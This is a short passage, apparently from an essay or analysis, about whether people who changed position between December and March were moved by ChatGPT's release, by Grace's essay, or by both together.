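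For people who changed position between December and March, the causes are much harder to separate. Most of Grace's readers had probably already seen ChatGPT, and her drafts and conversations may have influenced some people before the essay appeared. Someone alarmed by ChatGPT might also have gone looking for something to do, found Grace's essay that Christmas and changed their mind, even though neither the chatbot nor the essay would have been enough alone.
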